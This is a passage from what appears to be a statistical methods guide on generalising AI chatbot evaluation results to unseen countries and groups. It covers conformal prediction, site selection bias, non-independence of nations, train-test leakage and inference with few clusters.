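A company may also want a range for one person's score in an unseen country. Conformal prediction methods use rankings to build such ranges without assuming a distribution. The standard version treats all examples as exchangeable, which fails when people from the same country resemble each other. Dunn and colleagues therefore draw one person at random from each country, which makes the sample exchangeable with a person from a new country. The range then depends on who happens to be drawn. In one simulated dataset of 100 groups with 100 observations each, the lower end of a 90% range varied between −3.6 and −1.7 across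 repeated draws. Averaging over many draws makes the range more stable.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses all the examples in each group. Its method assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that neither the order of the groups nor the order of the examples within a group carries information. The analyst trains a prediction model on some of the groups, then measures its errors on the remaining K groups. Each of these K groups gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its examples. The last 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely large error, which stands for the unseen group.

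That last weight limits the claims a study can support. With five groups, the weight is one sixth, so any range meant to hold with more than 83% probability is infinitely wide, however many people each group has. A 95% range needs at least 19 groups, not counting those used for training.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with those of Dunn and colleagues in simulations that aimed to cover 80% of new observations. With 20 groups of two examples, half of them used for training, their method covered 85.5%. A simpler method, which averages the distributions of the tested groups and leaves out the infinite error, covered 76.6%. With 100 groups of five, the figures were 81.3% and 79.5%, so the choice of method matters most when there are few groups.

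*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) aims at a different guarantee, about the share of people in the new group whose results fall within the range. Applied to the chatbot, its method would find the median score in each of 19 countries and take the lowest. With at least 95% probability, about half or more of the people interviewed in the next country would score at or above that number. This guarantee is more useful to a company about to serve a whole population than one about a single randomly chosen person.

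Once a company has a few interviews from the new country, it can improve its prediction. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses about half of these interviews to adjust the prediction to the new country and the rest to help set the width of the range. Because the new country's sample is still incomplete, the method temporarily assigns it the sample size of a randomly chosen earlier country and removes that earlier country from the calculation. The guarantee holds only if a country's sample size is unrelated to its results, which may be false in a survey where the countries that are hardest to reach supply the fewest people and also have the lowest scores.

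### Three answers from the same twelve scores

Imagine the company tests 12 randomly chosen countries, with 1,000 people in each, and gets these scores: 58, 63, 65, 67, 68, 70, 71, 72, 74, 75, 77 and 80. The mean is 70 and s is 6.2. Before the study, the company defined a score below 60 as a failure.

| Method | Needs a bell curve? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the average | Roughly | The average is between 66 and 74 (95% confidence) |
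| Prediction interval | Yes | The next country will score between 56 and 84 (95%) |
| Failure bound | No | Up to 34% of countries could score below 60 (95% confidence) |
| Ranking, lower bound | No | The next country will score at least 58 (92%) |
| Ranking, two-sided | No | The next country will score between 58 and 80 (85%) |

The average is well above the cutoff, but the company can't rule out failure in a third of countries. If it had set the cutoff at 55, no country would have failed and the upper bound on the share of countries that fail would be 22%, but it can't switch to 55 after seeing a country score 58.

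Assuming a bell curve with the estimated mean and spread gives a more hopeful answer, with about 5% of countries below 60. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend reporting a similar figure alongside the prediction interval, the expected share of comparable studies with a meaningful benefit or harm. Such a share is easier to understand than a range, but it needs its own margin of error. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean and the spread, the share of countries below 60 could be as high as about 20% even if the bell curve is right. The remaining difference, between 20% and 34%, comes from assuming a bell curve, which 12 scores are too few to confirm.

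The prediction interval and the ranking bound give similar results for one new country, which could score in the high fifties. The company would have to decide whether it could accept such a score. Twelve groups are too few, by any of these methods, to support a public claim that the chatbot works in nearly all countries.

### Claims about the worst group

Some studies report their worst group's score to show how badly a method can do. That score is usually too high, because the sample probably leaves out the worst group of all. A random sample of 12 out of 200 countries has only a 6% chance of including the worst one.

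If a chatbot's true scores across countries follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, the lowest score among five countries averages about 64, among 12 about 62 and among 200 about 56. Testing the same chatbot on more groups will therefore tend to produce a lower minimum. Comparing the worst-group scores of two methods is fair only if researchers tested both on the same groups.

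Noise, by contrast, lowers the reported minimum, because a country can come last partly by chance in who took part. With 12 countries and only 50 people in each, the lowest measured score would average about 58, while the lowest true score among those countries would average about 62. A low minimum in a small sample may therefore exaggerate the problem in the tested groups, even though an untested group may have a worse one. Interviewing more people in the lowest-scoring country would correct the exaggeration but would not show whether an untested group does worse.

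Confidence falls quickly as a claim covers more new groups. By the same ranking argument, the probability that the next m groups all score at least as high as the lowest of K tested groups is K/(K + m). After testing 12 countries, the probability is 92% for one new country, 71% for the next five and 6% for all 188 remaining countries. To be 95% sure that no country in the world scores below the tested minimum, the company would have to test 190 of the 200.

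## Choosing groups and keeping them out of training

The formulas for the number of groups assume that researchers draw groups at random, but most researchers test whichever groups they can reach. If those groups are unusually easy, adding more like them narrows the margin of error without making the estimate more accurate. Researchers also can't use a group that helped train a method to test how the method handles new groups.

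### Ten trials that misjudged the next 101

Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, it had run randomised trials of the letters with 58 electricity companies at 111 sites, covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used data from the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the other 101. The prediction should have been fairly easy, since the first ten sites were spread across the country, included more than 500,000 households and used much the same letter.

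Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, compared with 1.3% at the other 101. Allcott tried two statistical corrections for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating, but neither helped. They predicted savings of about 1.7% and 1.9% at the other 101 sites. Errors this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across sites, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would usually fall within 0.3 points of the overall average.

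The early sites were favourable because electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to adopt the letters sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies also started with the customers who used the most electricity, then moved on to people with less to save. Allcott doubts that even all 111 sites allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the participating companies also differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

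The chatbot company could easily make the same mistake. It will probably start in countries with good survey firms and widespread internet access, which also tend to produce much of the text that language models learn from. If the chatbot does better in such countries, testing twenty more of them will make the estimate of its average performance more precise, but the estimate will still be too high for countries in general.

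### Four ways to choose groups

| Method | How the company would choose countries | What it could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw them from a list of all countries | An average, a range for the next country or a limit on failures, each with a calculated margin |
| Stratified random | Divide the list into regions and draw at random within each | The same, usually with a narrower margin for the average |
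| Purposive | Pick them for their known characteristics | Results for similar countries, if those characteristics explain the differences in results |
| Convenience | Test wherever it has partners or data | A description of the countries tested |

Random selection requires a complete list of groups and the cooperation of those drawn. Allcott describes an evaluation of American job training whose planners hoped to pick sites at random within 20 categories of size, region and quality. They approached 200 sites, but only 16 agreed to take part, which left them with something close to a convenience sample. An AI researcher who relies on existing surveys needs nobody's permission, but can draw only from the countries the surveys cover.

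Stratified sampling makes the average more precise when countries in the same region get similar results. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across countries and half of the variance lies between regions. If the company draws 12 countries from the whole list, the standard error of the average is about 1.4 points. If it instead draws from every region in proportion to how many countries the region has, differences between regions no longer add to the error, which falls to about 1.0 points, but the range for a new country stays as wide as before.

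Purposive sampling uses what researchers already know about the groups. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for choosing where to test a policy. The researcher first sets an upper limit on how much the policy's effect could differ between each pair of places. A computer then matches each place where the policy may apply to its nearest test site, and chooses the sites that minimise the sum of the limits for these pairs.

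Imagine that five countries score 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 on a scale that predicts the chatbot's gain, and the company can test only two. If it tests the countries at 2 and 10, the distances from all five countries to the nearest tested one add up to 3. If it tests the two extremes, they add up to 4. The rule therefore favours typical countries, though a researcher who wants to learn how effects vary may prefer unusual ones. *From Local to Global* (2019) recommends that anyone adding experiments to existing evidence choose the sites whose characteristics differ most from those already studied, because their results are hardest to predict from that evidence.

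Under Montiel Olea and colleagues' rule, conclusions about each untested place rest only on results from its nearest tested neighbour. Averaging several test sites would reduce noise, but it would also bring in places that may be quite different. They prove that, among nonrandom choices, their rule minimises the worst-case loss when effects may vary a lot. They also describe an alternative by Egami and Lee, who choose sites whose weighted averages resemble the places of interest. Researchers could then combine results from several tested countries to draw conclusions about a country with no close match.

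Studies comparing optimised with random site selection give mixed results. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used South Asian data and an economic model of how effects vary. Policies based on the sites its method preferred did much better than policies based on randomly chosen sites or on the sites with the largest expected effects. In simulations and a reanalysis of a microcredit experiment in Morocco, *Where To Experiment* also found that optimised selection beat random selection if the problem was reasonably large and the known characteristics were moderately informative about the effects. But in a simulation in *AExGym* (2024), random selection gave better predictions of whether a treatment would help or harm at untested sites. Its predictions kept improving as more sites were observed, while those of the optimised method stopped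 improving.

Purposive selection depends on knowing which characteristics matter, and AI researchers know little about what makes an alignment method work better in one country than another. Stratified random sampling is usually safer because it uses the same knowledge to spread the sample across those characteristics, but its margins of error remain valid even if that knowledge is wrong.

### Asking why groups differ

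How far a result extends depends partly on why groups differ. In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* (2022), Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath recommend drawing a diagram of what causes the result and marking the parts that vary between populations. The diagram shows which data and adjustments a researcher needs to extend the result to a new population.

Suppose the company's new training method helps young people more than old people, and the gain at each age is the same in every country. Average gains would differ between countries only because some have younger populations. The company could measure the gain at each age in a few countries and predict the average for any other country from its age distribution. But if culture changes how much a person of a given age benefits, these predictions will be wrong, and the company will have to sample more cultures.

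The evidence suggests that differences in the makeup of populations often explain little of the variation in results between places. Correcting for household characteristics didn't improve Allcott's predictions. In the thirty-country study by Wightman and colleagues, demographic reweighting hardly changed the spread of alignment scores.

Results can also repeat many times among similar groups and then fail elsewhere. Studies across countries and laboratories have repeatedly found that people generally give up more for someone close to them than for a stranger. *Generalizability is not optional* adapted the usual experiment for communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people can read and resources are scarce. Social closeness had no independent effect on generosity there, although it did among American participants. Checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully explain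 the difference.

A wider sample isn't always better, though. Bulbulia points out that a study of care for the elderly should not recruit young children. Similarly, a company that will sell its chatbot only in Europe gains little by testing it in Peru.

### Galton's problem

Even a large and varied set of countries may contain less information than it appears to. In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, a statistician in the audience, asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently. Galton's problem, as anthropologists call it, is that neighbours copy one another and related peoples inherit customs from common ancestors, so ten societies with the same custom may amount to one case counted ten times.

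Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) measured how similar nations are to their neighbours and to nations with related languages, using eight measures of economic development and cultural values (*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*). Geography and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations.

They then reviewed the 50 most-cited cross-national articles on economic development and the 50 most-cited on values. Only 42% of the development articles and 8% of the values articles contained at least one analysis that allowed for these connections. Across all 4,308 analyses in these articles, they estimated that 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values did so.

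To measure this harm, Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two national characteristics had no effect on each other. A standard analysis should find a false relationship in 5% of such datasets. It found one in up to 77% when nearby nations strongly resembled each other on both characteristics, and in 36% when the resemblance followed shared ancestry instead.

Common remedies did not work well. Adjusting for continent still left false positives in 35% of the datasets with strong geographic similarity, because countries within a continent also resemble their neighbours. The better methods estimate how similarity declines with distance on a map or on a family tree of languages. The map-based method still produced false positives in 23% of the datasets with strong geographic similarity. The language-based method eliminated the excess false positives when similarity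 came from shared ancestry.

Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics. After they controlled for geography and ancestry, six were compatible with no relationship. They don't regard those findings as refuted, because they mostly reanalysed simple early versions of each analysis.

These figures all concern relationships between national characteristics, such as whether chatbots match people less well in poorer countries. But similarity between countries affects averages too, because a study of K related countries has fewer than K independent results. Anthropologists have tried to solve this problem by leaving out closely related cultures, as in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 cultures. Claessens and colleagues note that this can't remove every connection and that a smaller sample has less statistical power.

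### How much thirty countries are worth

Suppose the company tests thirty countries, five in each of six regions, and that the true scores of two countries in the same region have a correlation of 0.5. Countries in different regions are unrelated. The calculation is the same as for people within countries, one level up. If there are K countries in all, with m in each region and a correlation of ρ within regions, then

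effective number of countries = K/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With K = 30, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of countries is 30/3 = 10. If τ is 5 points, the standard error of the average is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for thirty unrelated countries.

| Regions | Countries per region | Total countries | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
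| 6 | 20 | 120 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

With six regions, the effective number can't exceed 6/0.5 = 12, however many countries the company adds. Testing two countries in each region gives almost as much information as testing five. Spreading thirty countries over fifteen regions instead of six doubles the effective number.

This calculation treats the six regions as a sample from a larger set, which is right if the company wants to generalise to regions it hasn't visited or to cultures in general. If the six regions make up the whole world and the claim covers only today's countries, the company has a stratified sample that covers every region. Differences between regions then add no uncertainty to the average, which leaves only the variance within regions, half of the total. For regions of equal size, the same thirty countries would give an average about as precise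 as 60 countries drawn at random from the whole list, instead of 10.

When the claim is about a gain, the relevant correlation is between countries' gains, because two countries with similar opinions may still respond differently to a new training method. Before tuning, the SCPO training method produced similar small losses in Australia and New Zealand, as one would expect if they counted as nearly one country. But a single pair could match by chance, and estimating the correlation properly requires several countries in each of many regions.

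### Groups that share members

Demographic categories can overlap more directly. A study that reports separate results for women, graduates and people under 30 counts a 25-year-old woman with a degree three times.

Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them women and half graduates, with degrees equally common among women and men. Then 250 people are both women and graduates. Because the two groups of 500 share these 250 members, the chance errors in their averages have a correlation of 250/500 = 0.5. The true averages are also related, since anything that makes the chatbot work badly for women with degrees lowers both.

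Adding categories may provide no new information. Averaging the scores for women and men gives the average for all 1,000 people, and so does averaging the scores for graduates and non-graduates. A study that adds education to gender therefore has four groups instead of two but the same overall average. Because the 13 American groups in the study by Zhao and colleagues also overlap, they provide less information than 13 independent groups would.

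Researchers can keep groups from sharing members by defining each group as a combination of characteristics, such as women under 30 with degrees. Three characteristics with two categories each give eight combinations, and each person belongs to only one. Combinations that share a characteristic will probably still have related results. If all eight come from one country, they provide no evidence about other countries. They also provide little evidence about kinds of groups that the study never separated, such as religious minorities.

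### Dividing groups between training and testing

If a method learns from data about groups, researchers have to test it on groups that supplied none of that data. The simplest design is a single split. The company might train its method on twenty of its thirty countries and test the finished version on the other ten. It should pick the ten at random, perhaps within regions, so that the hardest countries don't all end up on one side. This makes the test countries representative of the thirty, but it can't make them representative of the world if the thirty are a convenience sample.

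A single split can be lucky or unlucky, so some researchers repeat it. With 100 random splits into 20 training countries and 10 test countries, the company would get 1,000 test scores, but they would come from only 30 countries, each tested about 33 times. If country scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, treating the 1,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.16 points, whereas 30 countries can't give a standard error much below 0.9.

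In leave-one-group-out testing, the company trains its method on 29 countries, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every country. Each country contributes a test score, and each version of the method learns from nearly all the data. But the thirty scores depend on one another, because any two training sets share 28 of their 29 countries. One unusual country can affect all thirty results, since the company tests one version on it and trains the other 29 with it.

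The ordinary standard error ignores these connections and may be too small. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can always give an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty from a single round of this kind of testing. A single split tests the version the company will sell, while leave-one-group-out testing evaluates the training procedure through thirty slightly different versions.

Random seeds cause a similar confusion. A seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training, so running the same training with a new seed gives a slightly different model. Repeating the training shows how much results vary by chance in training, but it doesn't show how much they vary between countries. Suppose the company tests five countries with 20 seeds each, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between countries and 1 point between seeds. Treating the 100 results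 as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct figure is 2.2, almost the same as with one seed per country.

### How test groups leak into training

Test groups can influence a method even if nobody trains on their data, most commonly when their results are used to choose between versions. Suppose the company tries 20 versions that are equally good, and that chance makes their averages in the test countries vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If it picks the version with the highest average, that version will look almost 2 points better than it is. The company has then used the test countries to design the method, so those countries are no longer unseen.

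The usual solution is to choose between versions using a third set of groups, called validation groups, and to use the test groups only once. In leave-one-group-out testing, the company would have to repeat the whole choice within each set of 29 countries, without using data from the thirtieth. This takes far more computing, but without it, each country's data would influence the choice of the version that the company later tests on that country.

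A test group can also enter training through shared respondents. If a researcher trains on graduates and tests on women, half of the women in the survey of 1,000 people are graduates and have already supplied training data. The researcher should put all of each person's answers in either the training set or the test set. Questions that appear in both sets also matter if the claim covers new questions. A method that has learned how 29 countries answered a question may do well in the thirtieth mainly because people answer it similarly everywhere.

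A test can be too easy if the held-out groups are closely related to the training groups, even when they share no data. A method trained on German and Swiss answers will probably do well in Austria, but that would be little evidence of how it would do in Ethiopia. The company can leave out a whole region at a time to test the method on countries that aren't closely related to any in the training set. With six regions, it would have only six such tests.

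Leaks from pretraining are the hardest to prevent. In pretraining, a language model learns from vast amounts of text before anyone adapts it to a particular use. That text probably mentions every country and may include the published results of the survey used as a test. Leaving Kenya out of later training doesn't remove it from pretraining. A good score for Kenya can show that the company needs no Kenyan training data of its own, but not that the chatbot would do well for a group missing from its pretraining text. Testing on answers given after the pretraining data ends can rule out memorised survey results, but not general knowledge of the country.

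### A name or a few examples

For an unseen group, the company may give the chatbot only a name or description, for example by asking it to answer as a Kenyan would, or it may first supply a few answers from Kenyans. Researchers need to test separately whether a method works from a name and whether it works from examples. A method that works from a name can serve a new group immediately, but if it needs ten examples, somebody must first collect them. Once a group has supplied examples, it is no longer unseen in the strict sense, and researchers should exclude those examples when scoring the method.

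Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, compared predictions made with and without such examples, using school mathematics instead of opinions. They wrote 100 problem templates in 15 languages, made 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers, and gave the problems to open models of many sizes. Their statistical model predicts a language model's score in a language from characteristics such as the language model's size, the number of web pages in the language and the distance between the language's grammar and that of English.

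They left out one language at a time, fitted the statistical model to the other 14, and predicted each language model's score in the missing one. They also recalculated the scaling of the data each time so that the missing language did not affect it. The typical error was 6.0 percentage points, 39% smaller than the error from using each language model's average score in the other languages. They then added results from a few templates in the missing language.

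| Templates from the new language | Error for one model's score (points) | Error for the average over models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

One or two templates made the predictions worse than having none, five made little difference, and ten clearly helped. Using so few templates probably hurt because a problem can be unusually hard in one language, which makes a single template misleading. In a separate analysis, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the difficulty of a template does vary considerably between languages.

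Ten templates helped because the characteristics of a language predict its general difficulty much better than they predict how a particular model will do in it. Those characteristics explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models' strengths differed by language. Apertus-70B, for example, was predicted to solve 75% of the English problems but solved 23%. A company that wants to know how its chatbot will do in a new language should therefore collect some data in that language, even if it knows how hard the language is for models in general.

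These results cover hundreds of combinations of model and language, but K is still 15. Enevoldsen and colleagues resampled the languages to calculate an interval of 5.2 to 6.9 around the 6.0. They chose the languages deliberately, so that features such as language family and the amount of available text would not always occur together. Five of the 15 are Germanic, and another six form pairs of close relatives, such as Hindi and Marathi. Leaving out any one of these 11 languages still leaves at least one close relative in the data. Japanese, Chinese, Arabic and Estonian have no such relative, and several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted. If prediction errors had a correlation of 0.5 between close relatives, the 15 languages would count as about eight independent ones. The error for a language with no relative in the set, such as Swahili, could well be larger than 6 points.

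The test also left each language out of only the statistical model. The language models may have seen plenty of text in that language during pretraining, and the analysis includes the number of web pages to estimate how much. Alignment scores may also be harder to predict than mathematics scores, because a mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, while opinions differ.

### How many groups to train on

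Learning theorists have studied how well a method trained on some groups will do on others. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter considered a learner trained on several tasks, drawn at random from a larger population, to prepare it for new ones. His guarantee for new tasks requires enough training tasks, however many examples each one has. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) derived a similar result for classifying unlabelled data from a new group. Their upper bound on the error has one part that shrinks with more examples per group and another that shrinks only with more groups.

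A simple case shows why. Suppose the company chooses among M versions of its method by their average scores in K training countries, and that it interviews enough people to know each country's true score exactly. Scores run from 0 to 1. If the countries are independent random draws, then with probability of at least 1 − δ, every version's average is within

√[ln(2M/δ)/(2K)]

of its average over the whole population of groups. The number of people interviewed doesn't appear. Halving the limit takes four times as many countries, while trying more versions raises it only slowly.

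For 20 versions, 20 countries and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.41, or 41 points on the chatbot's scale. It is still 18 points with 100 countries and 6 with 1,000. The limits are wide because they hold for any distribution of scores, including ones in which half the countries score 0 and half score 100. In practice, scores vary much less and the gap is usually far smaller. The theory explains why the number of training groups matters, but it is too pessimistic for a company to use in deciding how many it needs.

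In a single-split test, the company can't test on any country it used for training. The table shows what the test could establish with thirty countries if test scores have a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Training countries | Test countries | 95% margin for the average (points) | Share of countries that could fail if no test country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | ±6.2 | 45% |
| 20 | 10 | ±3.6 | 26% |
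| 15 | 15 | ±2.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 20 | ±2.3 | 14% |
| 5 | 25 | ±2.1 | 11% |

Moving from 5 test countries to 10 cuts the margin by 2.6 points, but moving from 20 to 25 cuts it by only 0.3. The loss from training on fewer countries depends on the company's method. The company can measure it using only the training countries, by training on 5, 10 and then 15 of them and checking how fast results improve on the remaining ones. If the improvement has levelled off by 10 countries, the other 20 are more useful for testing.

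If the method is still improving at 15 or 20 training countries, leave-one-group-out testing may be the better choice, since each round trains on 29 countries and tests on the one left out, until all 30 have been tested. The company would have to accept a less certain margin of error and pay for 30 rounds of training. A chatbot bought ready-made and never adapted to any country needs no training countries, so all 30 can be used for testing.

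## Analysing results from few groups

A company can choose its groups well and still analyse the results incorrectly, because much standard statistical software relies on approximations that are accurate only with many groups. Suppose the chatbot company compares its old and new training methods in five randomly chosen countries, with 1,000 people in each, and finds average gains of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. For a claim about countries in general, the sample size is five, even though the company has 5,000 measurements of gain.

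### One number per group

The simplest sound analysis takes those five averages and ignores the 5,000 rows behind them. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation, s, is 1.58. The standard error is s/√K, or 0.71, and dividing the mean by it gives t = 5.7. A t distribution with K − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom then gives a p-value of 0.005 and a 95% interval from 2.0 to 6.0 points. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average gain is zero.)

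Analysing only the five averages doesn't waste data, because the variation between them already includes the noise from sampling people. *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters* (Elff, Heisig and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about country characteristics such as wealth. A regression on group averages loses no information about these characteristics, because they can't explain differences between people in the same country.

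The same approach works for more complicated quantities. The company could estimate how the gain changes with age in each country, then run a t test on the five slopes. Ibragimov and Müller developed this method in 2010. Its main practical problem, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), is that some quantities can't be estimated within every group. The effect of national wealth can't be estimated within any one country, so the company would have to regress the five averages on wealth, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

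Across the seven countries used to test the SCPO training method, the average gain before tuning was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.3, and the p-value is 0.60. The results from these seven countries are too uncertain to show whether the method helps or harms on average.

The t test can fail badly when gains are very uneven. If a method gains about 1 point in 90% of countries and loses 9 points in the other 10%, its true average gain is zero. But a random sample of six countries will miss all the losing ones 53% of the time. The six gains will then be close to 1, so the t test will show a clear improvement, and no analysis of those six numbers could reveal the mistake.

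### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists usually keep all the rows and calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which Miller recommends for language model tests. In a regression, the calculation sums the residuals (the differences between actual and fitted values) within each group. It allows any pattern of correlation within a group but assumes that different groups are independent.

With few groups, the basic standard error is too small. It measures how far each country is from the average of the tested countries, which is closer to them than the true mean μ is. With K countries, the resulting variance is (K − 1)/K of what it should be, or 20% too small for five countries. Many researchers then multiply the standard error by 1.96, from the normal distribution, instead of 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the true average gain is zero, the two mistakes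 together produce a false alarm in about 15% of five-country studies instead of 5%.

The analyst can correct both problems by multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1) and using the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. When all the groups are the same size and the company wants only the average, the corrected result is identical to a t test on the K group averages. Miller's formula leaves out the factor K/(K − 1), which makes no practical difference for a test with 588 passages but does for a study of five countries.

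These corrections aren't enough when groups differ greatly in size. MacKinnon and colleagues find that inference with the standard correction can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. They cite simulations in which one group supplied half of the data and the false-alarm rate of a 5% test approached 50% as the number of groups rose to 201. The same imbalance occurs in studies of American corporate law, since about half of US incorporations are in Delaware.

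A jackknife usually does better. The analyst leaves out one group at a time, recalculates the estimate, and combines the changes:

variance = (K − 1)/K × sum of (estimate without the group − full estimate)²

Suppose the company averages all its interviews together, with half coming from one of its five countries and an eighth from each of the other four. If noise from sampling people is negligible, the standard cluster-robust variance would be 42% too small on average, even after the correction for K, while the jackknife variance would be about 2% too large.

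The recalculated estimates are also worth publishing. For the SCPO results, they would show readers how much the average gain depends on Mexico.

If the company wants to know whether its chatbot does better in countries with a local office than in those without, and only one country has an office, the standard error for that difference can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The regression fits the lone country's average exactly, so that country's residuals add up to zero and it seems to contribute no uncertainty. The jackknife can't help, because it would have to leave out the only country with an office, and the difference can't be estimated without it.

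### Sign-flip tests and the smallest possible p-value

A sign-flip test assumes only that gains are spread symmetrically around their true average, which is a weaker assumption than a bell curve. If that average is zero, a country was as likely to lose 3 points as to gain 3, so flipping the sign of any country's gain gives an equally likely result. The test calculates the average gain for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

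Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025) show in *Randomization Inference* that such a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size, if the symmetry holds. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) applies the same procedure to regressions, using one estimate per group and a t statistic instead of the average.

The effects in K countries can have 2^K combinations of signs. Even if every country gains, the combination in which every country loses is equally far from zero, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^K.

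| Groups (K) | Multiplier for a 95% t interval | Combinations of signs | Smallest sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

The company's five gains are all positive, so their sign-flip p-value is 0.063. The t test gave a lower value, 0.005, for the same numbers because it assumes that gains follow a bell curve.

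A p-value of 0.05 or lower requires at least six groups, and with exactly six, every group has to change in the same direction. If five countries gain 10 points each and the sixth loses a tenth of a point, the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.063.

When two sets of groups are compared, the number of groups also limits how small the p-value can be. Ritzwoller and colleagues retell the statistician Ronald Fisher's example of a colleague who said they could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two sets of four, so even identifying every cup correctly gives a p-value of 1/70.

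*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) met this kind of limit with countries. It tested whether language models notice local taboos hidden in ordinary requests, such as a Turkish user's plan to throw away bread. For seven countries, the researchers wrote the requests in both English and the local language. For Spain, France and Germany, models noticed more taboos when the requests were in the local language, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. For Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, they noticed more when the requests were in English, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers suggest that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English.

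The split between European and non-European countries is perfect, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.029. This is the smallest p-value possible with three countries on one side and four on the other, because there are 35 ways to choose three countries out of seven and 1/35 is 0.029. A single exception would have raised it to 0.14. The test also assumes that the seven countries are independent, although France borders both Germany and Spain. Choi and colleagues call the finding suggestive because the sample and the differences are small.

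In the same study, ten models recognised an average of 83.2% of taboos when asked about them directly and 49.9% when the taboos were hidden. All ten did worse with hidden taboos, and the reported p-value of 0.002 is the smallest possible with ten models. The groups in this test are models, so the result supports a claim about other models tested on the same countries. The ten models come from only seven developers. Counting each developer once would give a p-value of 0.016, which is still fairly strong evidence.

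### The wild cluster bootstrap

Sign flips can also be used in a regression on all the individual rows. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed this method, the wild cluster bootstrap, in 2008. To test whether the average gain is zero, the company would:

1. Fit the regression with the average gain fixed at zero and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each country and, on tails, reverse the sign of all that country's residuals.
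3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial dataset.
4. Run the full regression on the artificial data and record the estimate, or the estimate divided by its standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of coin tosses, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
6. Calculate how often the artificial results are at least as far from zero as the real one.

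If the regression contains only the average gain, the bootstrap is the same as the sign-flip test. It is useful when the company wants to adjust for age or income, or can't estimate a separate coefficient for each country.

In early simulations, the method worked well with as few as five groups, and researchers began to use it in studies with 5 to 19. But mathematicians had proved its validity only for large numbers of groups. In *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) worked out when it is valid for a small, fixed number of groups with many observations each. Group sizes may differ, but not dramatically, and the explanatory variables must vary in much the same way within every group. If the company studies the effect of age, for example, the spread of ages should be similar in each country. This condition is hard to meet for anything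 constant within a country, such as national wealth.

Under these conditions, the test's false-alarm rate is no higher than intended if it uses the plain estimate. If it uses the estimate divided by its standard error, the rate can be slightly too high, but by at most about 0.8 percentage points with eight or more groups. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) also finds that groups must be similar when there are only a few. When the number of groups grows, it is enough that no group holds a large share of the data.

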